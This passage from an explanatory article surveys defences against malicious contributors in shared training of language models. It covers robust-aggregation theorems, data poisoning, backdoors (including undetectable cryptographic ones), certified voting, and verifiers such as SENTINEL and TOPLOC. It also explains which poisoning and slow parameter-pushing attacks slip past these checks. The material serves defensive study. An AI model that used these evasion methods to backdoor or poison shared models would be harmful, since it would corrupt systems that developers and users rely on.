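The theorem assumes that the honest loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A language model's loss has no such simple shape. For losses like that, Allouah and colleagues set a more modest goal, which is to reach a point where the honest gradient is nearly zero and training would settle. The breakdown point stays the same, and the squared length of the remaining gradient that an algorithm can guarantee is at least

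$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

With 7 attackers among 70 contributors, this comes to 0.031 when $B^2$ is 0, 0.063 when it is 4, and 0.25 when it is 7. A model at a nearly flat point of the loss isn't necessarily good, so even a perfect guarantee of this kind would be weaker than the one for bowl-shaped losses.

Allouah's team also proved how well a simple method can do. A server collects one gradient from each contributor, combines them with a robust rule and takes a step. The quality of the rule depends on a number $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average must never exceed $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest gradients. If $\kappa B^2<1$, the average squared gradient over a long run is at most about

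$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

The best possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$. With that value, the method would work up to the breakdown point, and its error bound would be exactly four times the lower limit. Allouah's team knew of no rule that achieves this value. Nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of it, which gives an error of the same order as the lower limit but tolerates fewer attackers.

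An experiment on handwritten digits fits the theory. Ten honest contributors each held images of only one digit, and between one and nine attackers sent reversed gradients. The trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and Krum, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, consistently failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the contributors. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$ in the theorem.

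The upper bound assumes conditions that large runs don't meet. Each contributor must calculate its gradient on all of its data and send it after a single step. Covenant-72B's peers took 30 steps on samples of text and then compressed the result heavily. Malinovsky and colleagues extended the theory to random samples, momentum and Muon, a newer optimiser (the method that turns gradients into parameter changes). Their bound also includes an error from heterogeneity that no choice of step size or momentum can remove. They didn't measure the constants in their neural-network tests, so it isn't clear how close those tests were to the breakdown point.

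Still, the theory suggests that projects are more vulnerable when their contributors hold dissimilar data. Covenant-72B's peers trained on pieces of one collection, so their honest updates should have been fairly similar. Hospitals with different patients, or national institutes with different languages, are likely to have a larger $B$ and to tolerate a smaller share of attackers.

### Attacking with data alone

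Robust aggregation assumes that an attacker can send any update. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, in some settings, a coordinator gains nothing by forcing everyone to calculate their updates correctly from signed data. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients, it can also get as close as it likes to that target by calculating its gradients correctly from false data.

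The theorem is about personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model and a penalty keeps it near a shared one. It has four main conditions:

- Each user's loss is convex.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The false gradients converge, meaning that they settle down to a fixed value.
- The system has a property called local PAC* learning. An honest user who supplies enough data will, with high probability, end up with a local model close to the one they wanted, whatever data the others have supplied.

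The proof depends on the last condition, even though it sounds like a safety feature. The attacker first works out which local model would produce the gradients it wants to send, then creates a large dataset consistent with that model. Because the system reliably learns a local model from each user's data, it learns the attacker's too, and that model pulls the shared one to the target.

An attacker of this kind could share its whole dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly. Where there is no clear right answer, as in content moderation, it could also claim that the data reflect its honest opinion. Farhadkhani's team add that ignoring such users as outliers may be unethical, since it can mean ignoring a minority. They recommend a penalty that limits any one user's influence on the shared model. This penalty is closely related to the geometric median.

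Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested the idea on image classifiers. They started with a harmful gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one. False data did less damage overall than false gradients, partly because a small image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust and a network has far more parameters. But in the worst cases the poisoned images were just as destructive. Poisoning as little as 1 per cent of the data could reduce a classifier to guessing, and some attacks succeeded even against Multi-Krum.

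These attackers had the unusual advantages of knowing the model's current weights and being able to make new poison at every step, whereas someone who plants documents on the web has to write them in advance. The attackers also tried to ruin the classifier, which any coordinator would notice. Still, the experiments show that correct calculation does not guarantee protection against sabotage, even outside the convex case.

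### Without a central server

Krum and the trimmed mean need someone who can see every update in a round and knows how many attackers to expect. *PoCQ* (2026) notes that this requirement conflicts with peer-to-peer training. It also conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects privacy by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates.

In a peer-to-peer network, contributors can use gossip, where each one repeatedly moves its parameters a little towards those of its neighbours:

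$$x_i^{\text{new}}=x_i-\eta\sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)$$

At each step, contributor $i$ takes the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, multiplies each by the weight $w_{ij}$ of its link to neighbour $j$, and adds them up. It then moves its own value by this sum times the step size $\eta$. Without attackers, all contributors gradually reach the average. An attacker can move its neighbours' values anywhere, and the damage then spreads to the rest of the network. Robust versions shrink or discard the largest differences before adding them up.

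Attackers here can also send different values to different neighbours, which lowers the breakdown point from one half to one third even if everyone is connected to everyone else. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, extended this result to networks of any shape. The best possible guarantee holds only while twice the weight of the attackers next to any honest contributor is below the network's algebraic connectivity, a number that is low when the honest part of the network is easy to split.

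Ten honest contributors who are all linked to one another with weight 1 have a connectivity of 10, so they can tolerate four attackers linked to everybody. If the same ten form a ring, each with only two honest neighbours, the connectivity is about 0.38, and there is no guarantee against even one attacker. Gaucher and colleagues propose a practical rule with a proven guarantee up to half of the maximum weight.

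Gossip also takes many steps to bring contributors into agreement, and attackers can add some bias at each step. However, the contributors may not need to agree perfectly. In the experiments in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, the model learned despite small differences between their gradients in a round.

### Tests on language models

Most tests of these rules use small image classifiers. Tests on language models are recent, and their results depend heavily on the attacker's goal.

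Robust rules seem to work reasonably well against attackers who only want to make the model worse. Malinovsky and colleagues trained a 38-million-parameter model on children's stories with seven honest contributors and two attackers. They combined the updates using RFA, a version of the geometric median. The table shows the model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next byte of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

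| Optimiser | No attack | Push in a harmful direction | Reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (plain gradient steps) | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

With Muon, the attacks had little effect, and the choice of optimiser mattered much more than the attacks. All of these runs used RFA, so they don't show whether a plain average would have done as well.

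The same team's image tests suggest that it sometimes would. With mild attacks from a fifth of the contributors, the plain average matched or beat RFA in all twelve comparisons. RFA did better against an attacker who could test four false updates on it and send the most harmful one. Accuracy fell from 88.7 to 10 per cent with the plain average, which is no better than guessing, and from 88.1 to 36.5 per cent with RFA. RFA therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points when nobody attacked, but it only partly protected the model against a determined attacker.

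Those image tests also confirm that heterogeneity matters. With nearly a third of the contributors attacking, Muon's accuracy was 90 per cent when the honest contributors had similar data and 69 per cent when their data were very different.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, compared several rules on two small language models that sorted news stories and questions by topic. The rules included Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to contributors whose updates stay suspiciously alike, since one party may control them all. The team's own method, which trains a small neural network to spot inconsistent groups of updates, was the most accurate in all four comparisons, and Multi-Krum was the least. The gap between them was 2 to 3 percentage points on the news stories and 4 to 7 on the questions.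 The main comparison doesn't include a plain average, so it doesn't show how much any of the defences helped.

Backdoors are harder to stop. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters using adapters from ten contributors, up to four of them malicious. With RFA, five kinds of backdoor still worked between 47 and 91 per cent of the time. A defence called FLAME caught fewer than a third of the malicious updates in every test on one task, and rejected about half of the honest ones. Adding enough random noise to the updates blocked every backdoor, but the model then wrote gibberish.

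The paper's own defence relies on the attackers' updates being more alike than the honest ones, because the attackers shared a goal. It links contributors whose updates are similar, looks at each one's position in the resulting network and excludes those whose position is unusual. It caught 95.5 per cent of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 2.3 per cent of honest ones. Attackers who knew how the defence worked could try to make their updates more varied. The models also performed poorly, with a perplexity of about 353 under the new defence and over 250,000 under plain averaging, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a usable assistant would respond.

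Sometimes malicious updates don't stand out from honest ones. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, contributors who trained on harmful answers reduced the model's safety score by up to 70 percentage points, and six established defences recovered at most 4 points. The paper's explanation is that training a model to answer harmful questions fully changes its parameters in much the same way as the honest contributors' training, which teaches it to answer ordinary questions fully. Further safety training after aggregation recovered up to 69 points.

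A model can acquire a backdoor even when no contributor is malicious. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) spread poisoned examples thinly across the datasets of honest contributors, as could happen if they all downloaded material from the same unreliable source. With less than 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 85 per cent of the time. Defences designed to catch malicious contributors were ineffective; a rule that discards unusual updates can't remove a pattern that most updates share.

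Robust rules also take computing time. Krum compares every pair of updates in full, so 70 contributors require 2,415 comparisons per round. This is manageable for adapters with a few million numbers but slow for complete models. The computation in Li and colleagues' method grows with the square of the number of contributors, and the method must also train its neural network in every round. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule with strong guarantees whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. The paper reports a marginal loss of accuracy when there is no attack.

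### What the large runs use

Covenant-72B's training used the simplest of these ideas. After the validator chose the updates, the system rescaled each one relative to the median length, and the peers took a plain average. Lidin and colleagues don't mention Krum, a trimmed mean or a coordinate-wise median.

In the example with seven contributors, rescaling the attacker's −20 to the median length would turn it into −1, and the average would be about 0.7. The model would still move in the right direction, but more slowly. Rescaling protects a run from sudden takeover, but a patient attacker could keep pushing in one direction with updates the same length as everyone else's.

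The compression may be one reason for not using a coordinate-wise median. In each block of 4,096 parameters, a Covenant-72B peer sent changes for only 64, or 1.6 per cent, and the rest counted as zero. With about 17 updates in a typical round, the median change to a parameter would be zero unless at least nine peers sent changes to it in the same direction. The median could therefore have discarded much of the honest peers' updates.

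Pluralis-8B also relied on averaging, and INTELLECT-2 avoided the problem because its outside contributors sent only answers.

None of these rules limits the number of attackers, and one attacker can use Sybil identities to become a majority. If Ana held nine of the 17 places in a round of Covenant-72B, rescaling would give each of her nine updates the same influence as anyone else's. The run relied on the validator's choices and the cost of eight B200 chips for each extra peer to prevent this.

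## Why robust aggregation does not guarantee alignment

Suppose a shared run keeps its attackers below the breakdown point, uses the best available aggregation rule and meets every condition of the theorems. The resulting model could still recommend a charcoal grill in the living room. Its developers would call it misaligned, meaning that it has dispositions they didn't want, but no theorem would have failed. The reasons are as follows:

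1. The theorems limit how far the model can end up from the lowest average loss on the honest contributors' data. They put no limit on what it does in a particular conversation.
2. Bad behaviour can itself lower the average loss, because a language model lowers its loss by imitating its training text, including any bad advice.
3. Rare behaviour hardly affects an average.
4. An "honest" contributor is one that follows the procedure, whatever it wants the model to do.

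Text from honest contributors can still be bad training data. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, point out that genuine users also write hate speech and misinformation, and that propagandists try to get them to spread more of it. People also rarely write about some serious dangers. If few contributors mention carbon monoxide, a model that imitates them perfectly will rarely mention it either.

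Honest contributors can also have an agenda. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that activists, companies and politicians have strong incentives to promote their views through the data they supply. A charcoal company could submit, under its own name, thousands of stories that make indoor barbecues look appealing, despite the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning. It would still count as honest in all the theorems if it calculated every update correctly.

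A rare behaviour can have little effect on the average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change to the model raises its loss by 5 on one passage in 100,000, and that these passages are all about heating. The average loss rises by 0.00005. In the earlier example with 7 attackers among 70 contributors, which also used invented constants, no algorithm could guarantee an error below 0.016 even in the most favourable case. That is about 300 times the rise in average loss, so the guarantee could not rule out the change.

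### A slow push that nobody opposes

Imagine a parameter that matters only when a rare trigger phrase appears. The honest contributors have no text containing the phrase, so their updates to this parameter are just noise: −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. One attacker sends 0.02 in every round. (These numbers are invented too.)

With $k=1$, the trimmed mean drops the −0.02 update and one of the two 0.02 updates. The other five average 0.004. If honest data never push the parameter back, it moves by 4 in 1,000 rounds. The median stays at 0 unless the attacker gets more places in the run. The table shows the total movement after 1,000 rounds, with $k$ equal to the number of attackers.

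| Attackers, alongside six honest contributors | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 10 | 10 |

The trimmed mean does worse than the plain average here because it also discards the honest updates that pull hardest against the attacker. Every update the attacker sends matches one from an honest contributor, so none is an outlier. In a real model, few parameters are this isolated, and training on other text might undo some of the attacker's change. But a backdoor works best if ordinary text doesn't disturb it, so an attacker has a reason to look for isolated parameters.

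### Certificates from voting

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *FLCert* that robust aggregation limits the change in a model's parameters but does not guarantee any of its predictions. Their method does guarantee predictions, by having $N$ separate models vote on every answer. The coordinator uses user IDs to assign each contributor permanently to one of $N$ groups, and each group trains one of the models.

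A malicious contributor can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst, that model takes one vote from the winning answer and gives it to the runner-up. If the winner has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up has $n_z$, the answer cannot change as long as the number of malicious contributors is at most

$$m^*=\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_z-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 400 votes against 90, up to 155 malicious contributors can't change the answer, whatever attack they use. The limit is 154 if the runner-up would win a tie. This guarantee is called a certificate.

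In a test on handwritten digits with 1,000 contributors and 500 groups, Cao and colleagues guaranteed the right answer for 81 per cent of the images, whatever 100 malicious contributors did. With plain federated averaging, a single malicious contributor reduces the guaranteed share to zero.

Certified ensembles lose accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such ensemble classified 74.2 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly when nobody attacked, compared with 86.6 per cent for plain averaging. Using more groups can let the ensemble tolerate more attackers, but it makes each model worse. An ensemble also requires training, storing and running many models, and the Covenant-72B project had trouble attracting enough peers to train one.

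The certificate may be too pessimistic because it assumes that one bad contributor completely controls its group's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate the worst effect false labels could have on such a vote.

Language is harder to certify than digits because a model produces a long series of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on every token and distinguish a guarantee against any change from a guarantee against a particular harmful one. Suppose 20 models are completing the sentence "Use a charcoal grill only …", and 12 vote for "outdoors", 6 for "outside" and 2 for "indoors". Three corrupted models could tie "outside" with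 "outdoors", which would do no harm, but it would take five to tie the dangerous answer, "indoors", with "outdoors".

Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small models, each on 100 examples, to choose software tools for an AI agent by voting. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the choice. But the models chose the right tool only 67 per cent of the time, and an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. In another experiment, 20 models learned from preference votes. With one poisoned example, about the first six tokens of an answer were guaranteed not to change, on average, and with nine the guarantee covered half a token or less. The models' voting worked better in practice than these guarantees suggest. When the researchers poisoned a tenth of the preference votes, having the models vote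 cut the success of their most effective attack from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent.

These certificates for language are measured in poisoned examples, and one contributor may supply thousands. The coordinator could address this by keeping each contributor's data in one group, as Cao and colleagues do, but Ana could still register fifty accounts and place data in up to fifty groups.

A certificate also shows only that attackers did not change the answer. If most of the honest groups learned from the same camping stories, their models would recommend the charcoal grill by a wide margin, and that advice would receive a strong certificate.

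### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it is sometimes impossible for an auditor to find a backdoor by inspecting a single finished model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers instructions for altering small details of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

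The company can build such a backdoor with digital signatures, like those on the credentials in the Pluralis-8B run. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The company adds a signature check to the model, so that the model changes its decision if the altered details contain a valid signature. If nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one application on which the clean and backdoored models differ. This backdoor can also survive further training.

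Another kind stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights, the code and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but rigs the random numbers that the procedure starts from. The proofs cover two simple types of model:

- For models built on random Fourier features, which combine randomly chosen waves, detecting the rigged numbers would be as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already base encryption on the difficulty of such problems.
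- For a neural network with one hidden layer, detection would be as hard as finding a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points that somebody has hidden in a large random network.

The results depend on the standard assumption that these problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The proofs that allow full inspection of the model don't cover large language models. In all of these results the attacker is whoever runs the training, so in a shared run they are mainly a reason to worry about the coordinator.

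A contributor who supplies only data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels, or desired answers, on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with equally many examples of the same kind can run the same training and reconstruct the rule for recognising it.

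Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When it depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than guessing.

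The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, though, and after an accident an investigator may have only one. The theorem also doesn't apply to anyone who can change the weights directly, and Covenant-72B's peers sent changes to the weights. These proofs don't establish whether a cryptographic backdoor would survive averaging with honest updates.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. Suppose somebody has rigged a calculator to get 37 + 45 wrong. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of the results, 57 + 25. The answer is still 82, but the saboteur could not have known which calculations to rig. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

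The method can remove even an undetectable backdoor, but only if the right answers approximately follow certain kinds of function, such as linear or polynomial ones. Nobody has found such a function that describes good advice about heating a flat.

### Are large models impossible to secure?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that no large model trained on data from very different users can be both highly accurate and secure. Their premises are:

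- Developers need so much text that they have to use unverified material from ordinary users, some of them fake. Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.
- The most accurate models have enormous numbers of parameters and memorise their training data.
- Genuine users disagree. They would complete the sentence "Vaccines are …" in very different ways.
- Training relies on averaging the users' gradients, so securing it is at least as hard as calculating a secure average.

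They then prove a limit on secure averages. If $f$ of $N$ users are malicious and no user's vector (list of numbers) is longer than $\Delta$, no method can guarantee a squared error of at most

$$\frac{f^2}{2(N-f)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the squared error cannot fall below a million for a model with a trillion parameters when one user in a thousand is malicious.

A squared error of a million may be less serious than it sounds. It corresponds to an error of length 1,000, and the calculation takes the maximum length, $\Delta$, to be about a million. The error is therefore about 0.1 per cent of the maximum, the same as the malicious users' share. A small error could still be dangerous if an attacker concentrated it on one behaviour, but the theorem doesn't show how much harm it would do.

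El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that an honest majority can train a model securely if every user has plenty of data from the same source. Covenant-72B's peers came fairly close to meeting this condition, but the people who wrote the web text they trained on did not.

Allouah and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the impossibility paper, offer a partial reply. They call earlier lower limits on the error of robust learning "essentially vacuous" when contributors have different data. In one of their tests, seven honest contributors each held a single, different data point and three others attacked. A robust method still learned the task, which the earlier theory could not explain. But their theorem still sets a limit on error that no algorithm can beat.

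The argument's premises also apply to companies that train alone, because they too use web text by unknown authors. A model that nobody can prove secure may still behave well.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, think researchers have exaggerated the danger by assuming far too many attackers. Some published attacks require control of a quarter of the contributors. Gboard has about a billion installations, so such an attack would require about 250 million phones. The team tested plain averaging, with no defence, against shares of attackers it considered realistic. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models in per cent.

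| Test | No attack | 0.1% of contributors use false data | 0.01% send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

False updates could still reduce accuracy by up to ten percentage points, but simple defences prevented nearly all the damage. With a robust rule, attacks from even 1 per cent of contributors reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent in most tests. Capping the length of each update protected the model as well as more elaborate rules. In groups of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, false data had no effect even with plain averaging. Shejwalkar's team considers false updates unlikely in these groups because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software.

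This is good evidence that a few compromised phones can't ruin a keyboard model. It is much weaker evidence about dispositions, because all the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. The team left out backdoors, which are meant to leave accuracy unchanged. Small percentages of attackers are also realistic only when there are a very large number of contributors. Covenant-72B used about 17 updates in a typical round, so a single attacker would have supplied about 6 per cent of them, with no contract to discourage the attack.

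Newer work on language models often still assumes many attackers. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tests models with 7 and 8 billion parameters when 20 to 50 per cent of the contributors are malicious, so the objection about unrealistic numbers applies to it too. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a subtler attack than ruining the model, in which malicious contributors train their copies to refuse questions on one chosen topic and the shared model learns to refuse them too. The server in that experiment used plain averaging, so the result doesn't show whether a robust aggregation rule would have helped.

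For language models, a percentage may be the wrong measure of danger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text. Those models were trained centrally, but the result makes a tiny share of attackers much less reassuring.

### When honest contributors disagree

Robust aggregation rules treat an update's distance from the others as a sign that something is wrong. That makes sense for machines doing the same calculation, but people may send unusual updates because they hold different values. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn against dismissing outliers for this reason, and give the example of hate speech, where genuine users will inevitably disagree about which words are abusive.

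Suppose ten community groups train a model to moderate an online forum. Eight propose no change to a certain parameter. The other two propose +1 because their members use a word for themselves that everyone else considers a slur. The plain average is 0.2, so the two groups have influence in proportion to their number. The median and the trimmed mean with $k=2$ are both 0, so the two groups have no influence. If the coordinator only capped each update at a length of 1, the two groups would keep their proportional influence, but two attackers would have just as much.

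Voting can also silence a minority. If the coordinator assigns people to groups at random, a small minority will rarely dominate a group, and the certificate will show that the majority's answer is very secure.

The majority may also be wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the American Psychiatric Association's manual once listed homosexuality as a mental illness. In the charcoal case, two poison control centres might be the only contributors with many warnings about carbon monoxide. A rule that discarded the most unusual updates could remove the influence of the warnings the family needed.

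Separate versions of a model, as in personalised federated learning or Tapestry, can settle some disagreements, such as who the greatest tennis player is, but not those on the forum, where one model determines what everybody may post. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want researchers to build large, secure public collections of human judgements about how such systems should behave. The coordinator would still have to decide whose judgements to collect, and what to do about the two groups if most people disagreed with them.

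## Checking that contributors did the declared work

The guarantees of robust aggregation depend on enough contributors following the procedure, but a coordinator can't see how a stranger produced an update. The stranger may have copied another contributor's update, skipped most of the training to save electricity, or used a cheaper model than the one they named. The available checks range from scoring an update, which takes little extra work, to mathematical proofs that take far more work than the training itself.

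### Scoring updates by their effect

Gauntlet, the method that chose the updates for Covenant-72B, judges an update by what it does to the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an earlier trial on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. (Dare and Steeves, who later fell out over Bittensor, were both co-authors.) The validator applies a small step of a peer's update $\Delta$ to a copy of the model and measures how far the loss falls on a batch of text $D$:

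$$\text{score}(D)=\mathcal L(\theta,D)-\mathcal L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the current parameters and $\beta$ the size of the trial step. The trial step is smaller than the real training step because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many.

Each peer has its own assigned text in each round, and the validator scores the peer's update by how much it lowers the loss on that text and on a random sample. Suppose Ana's update lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.985 on her assigned text and from 3.000 to 2.990 on the random text, which gives scores of 0.015 and 0.010. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so the validator treats the higher score on the assigned text as a sign that Ana used it, and records +1. If she kept copying Ben's updates, which he makes from other text, she would get +1 and −1 about equally often, and her running average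 would stay near zero.

The validator multiplies that average by a rating of how well Ana's updates do on random text. The rating works rather like a chess rating, comparing a few peers each round, because raw scores vary too much between rounds. The validator also runs checks that take very little compute on a larger number of peers. It checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own to see whether the peer's model is out of date. Failing any of these checks cuts the peer's running average by a quarter.

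Each of the trial's 20,000 rounds used the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers. The resulting model did about as well as one that the team trained centrally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, and on an easy science test the peers' model scored 59.2 per cent against the central model's 58.9. But the team can only estimate how much text the peers processed, at 100 to 200 billion tokens against 120 billion for the central model, so the comparison doesn't show which method would produce the better model from the same amount of text.

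This uncertainty comes from Gauntlet's deliberate choice to pay for useful updates and let peers change the code, the settings and the amount of data if that helps. A good score is therefore evidence that an update lowered the loss and that the peer probably used its assigned text, but not that the peer used only that text. Ana could add a thousand stories about indoor barbecues to her assignment and still score well, because the validator's text would rarely mention the subject.

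Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and that a peer can send one bad update before its score drops. The validator scored only five peers per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates it used had not been fully tested. The reward formula discourages Sybil identities by squaring the scores. If ten graphics cards score 10 when run as one peer and 1 each when run as separate peers, the single peer counts for 100 and the ten separate peers for 10 in total. This deters people who want money, but someone who wanted influence over the model would care more about places in the top 15, which all had equal weight.

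### Watching the signals between stages

When each contributor holds only one slice of the model, called a stage, as in Pluralis-8B, there may be no complete update to score. The stages pass activations, which are lists of numbers, forward and gradients back. The Pluralis Research paper *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting trusted "verifier" machines between the stages to look for unusual numbers.

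Each verifier keeps a running average $m_t$ of the activations from the $d$ machines at its stage:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_t^{(r)}$$

Here $h_t^{(r)}$ is what machine $r$ sent at step $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.9, so the average changes slowly. The verifier measures how far each machine's numbers are from the average in four ways, and compares these distances with those recently measured for honest machines. If the middle half of the honest distances runs from 0.9 to 1.1, a width of 0.2, and the median is 1.0, then with the conventional multiplier of 1.5 the verifier would flag any distance more than 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 from the median. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms rare. It normally bans a machine after five flags, but bans it immediately for a very large deviation.

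In the main tests, 128 machines trained a 600-million-parameter model in 16 stages, with two attackers among the eight machines at each stage. Only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
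| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with carefully chosen noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses do little damage. They do much less harm than the ones it catches, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means a perplexity about 19 per cent higher, which a coordinator would want to avoid. When three of the eight machines at each stage used a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL caught 87 to 92 per cent of them, and 8 to 18 per cent of the machines it flagged were honest. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it caught 69 per cent. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of every eight machines it flagged were honest.

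The method is cheap because the verifiers can run on ordinary processors. Having a second machine repeat every calculation would catch everything in these tests but halve the speed of training. However, SENTINEL's savings depend on the assumptions that the coordinator runs the verifiers and the first and last stages, that all the machines are honest during a warm-up period (1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the tests), and that attackers are always a minority at every stage.

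The last of these is hard to guarantee. If the coordinator assigns machines at random to $p$ stages of $d$ machines each, the team proves that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when the total number of attackers $b$ satisfies

$$b\le\frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\frac p\varepsilon}$$

With 16 stages of 100 machines and 99 per cent certainty, this allows 492 attackers among 1,600 machines. With stages of eight machines, as in the main tests, the right side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. (It is too cautious here, because three attackers can never be half of eight.)

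The SENTINEL paper tests its method against attempts to disrupt training and leaves protection against backdoors to other defences. The attacker in Ersoy's experiment changed its slice gradually and hardly affected the loss. A detector that looks for sudden departures from a slowly moving average might well miss such an attack, but nobody has reported testing this.

### Spot checks on generated answers

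INTELLECT-2's coordinator wanted to check that contributors had used the right model to generate the answers they sent. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For every 32 tokens of an answer, the contributor submits a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. The fingerprint uses the largest values because rounding errors on different graphics cards affect large numbers less than small ones.

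The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the finished answer and compares the values. It can process all the tokens at once, whereas the contributor had to produce them one by one, so the check is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. The verifier allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. Honest answers checked on other hardware or software had at most 28 such differences. Answers written under a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67, and answers from a different model had at least 125, so the method made no mistakes in these tests.

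A coordinator can save more time by checking a random sample. Suppose a contributor receives $r$ for an accepted batch, honest work costs it $c$, and a fake costs nothing. If the coordinator checks a share $q$ of the batches and charges a penalty $P$ for each fake it finds, honesty pays better when

$$r-c>(1-q)\,r-qP,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\,(r+P)>c$$

If a contributor is paid 1 for work that costs 0.8 to do, and a tenth of the batches are checked, the penalty has to exceed 7 to make cheating unprofitable. This calculation applies to people who cheat to save money, but a saboteur may be willing to pay the penalty.

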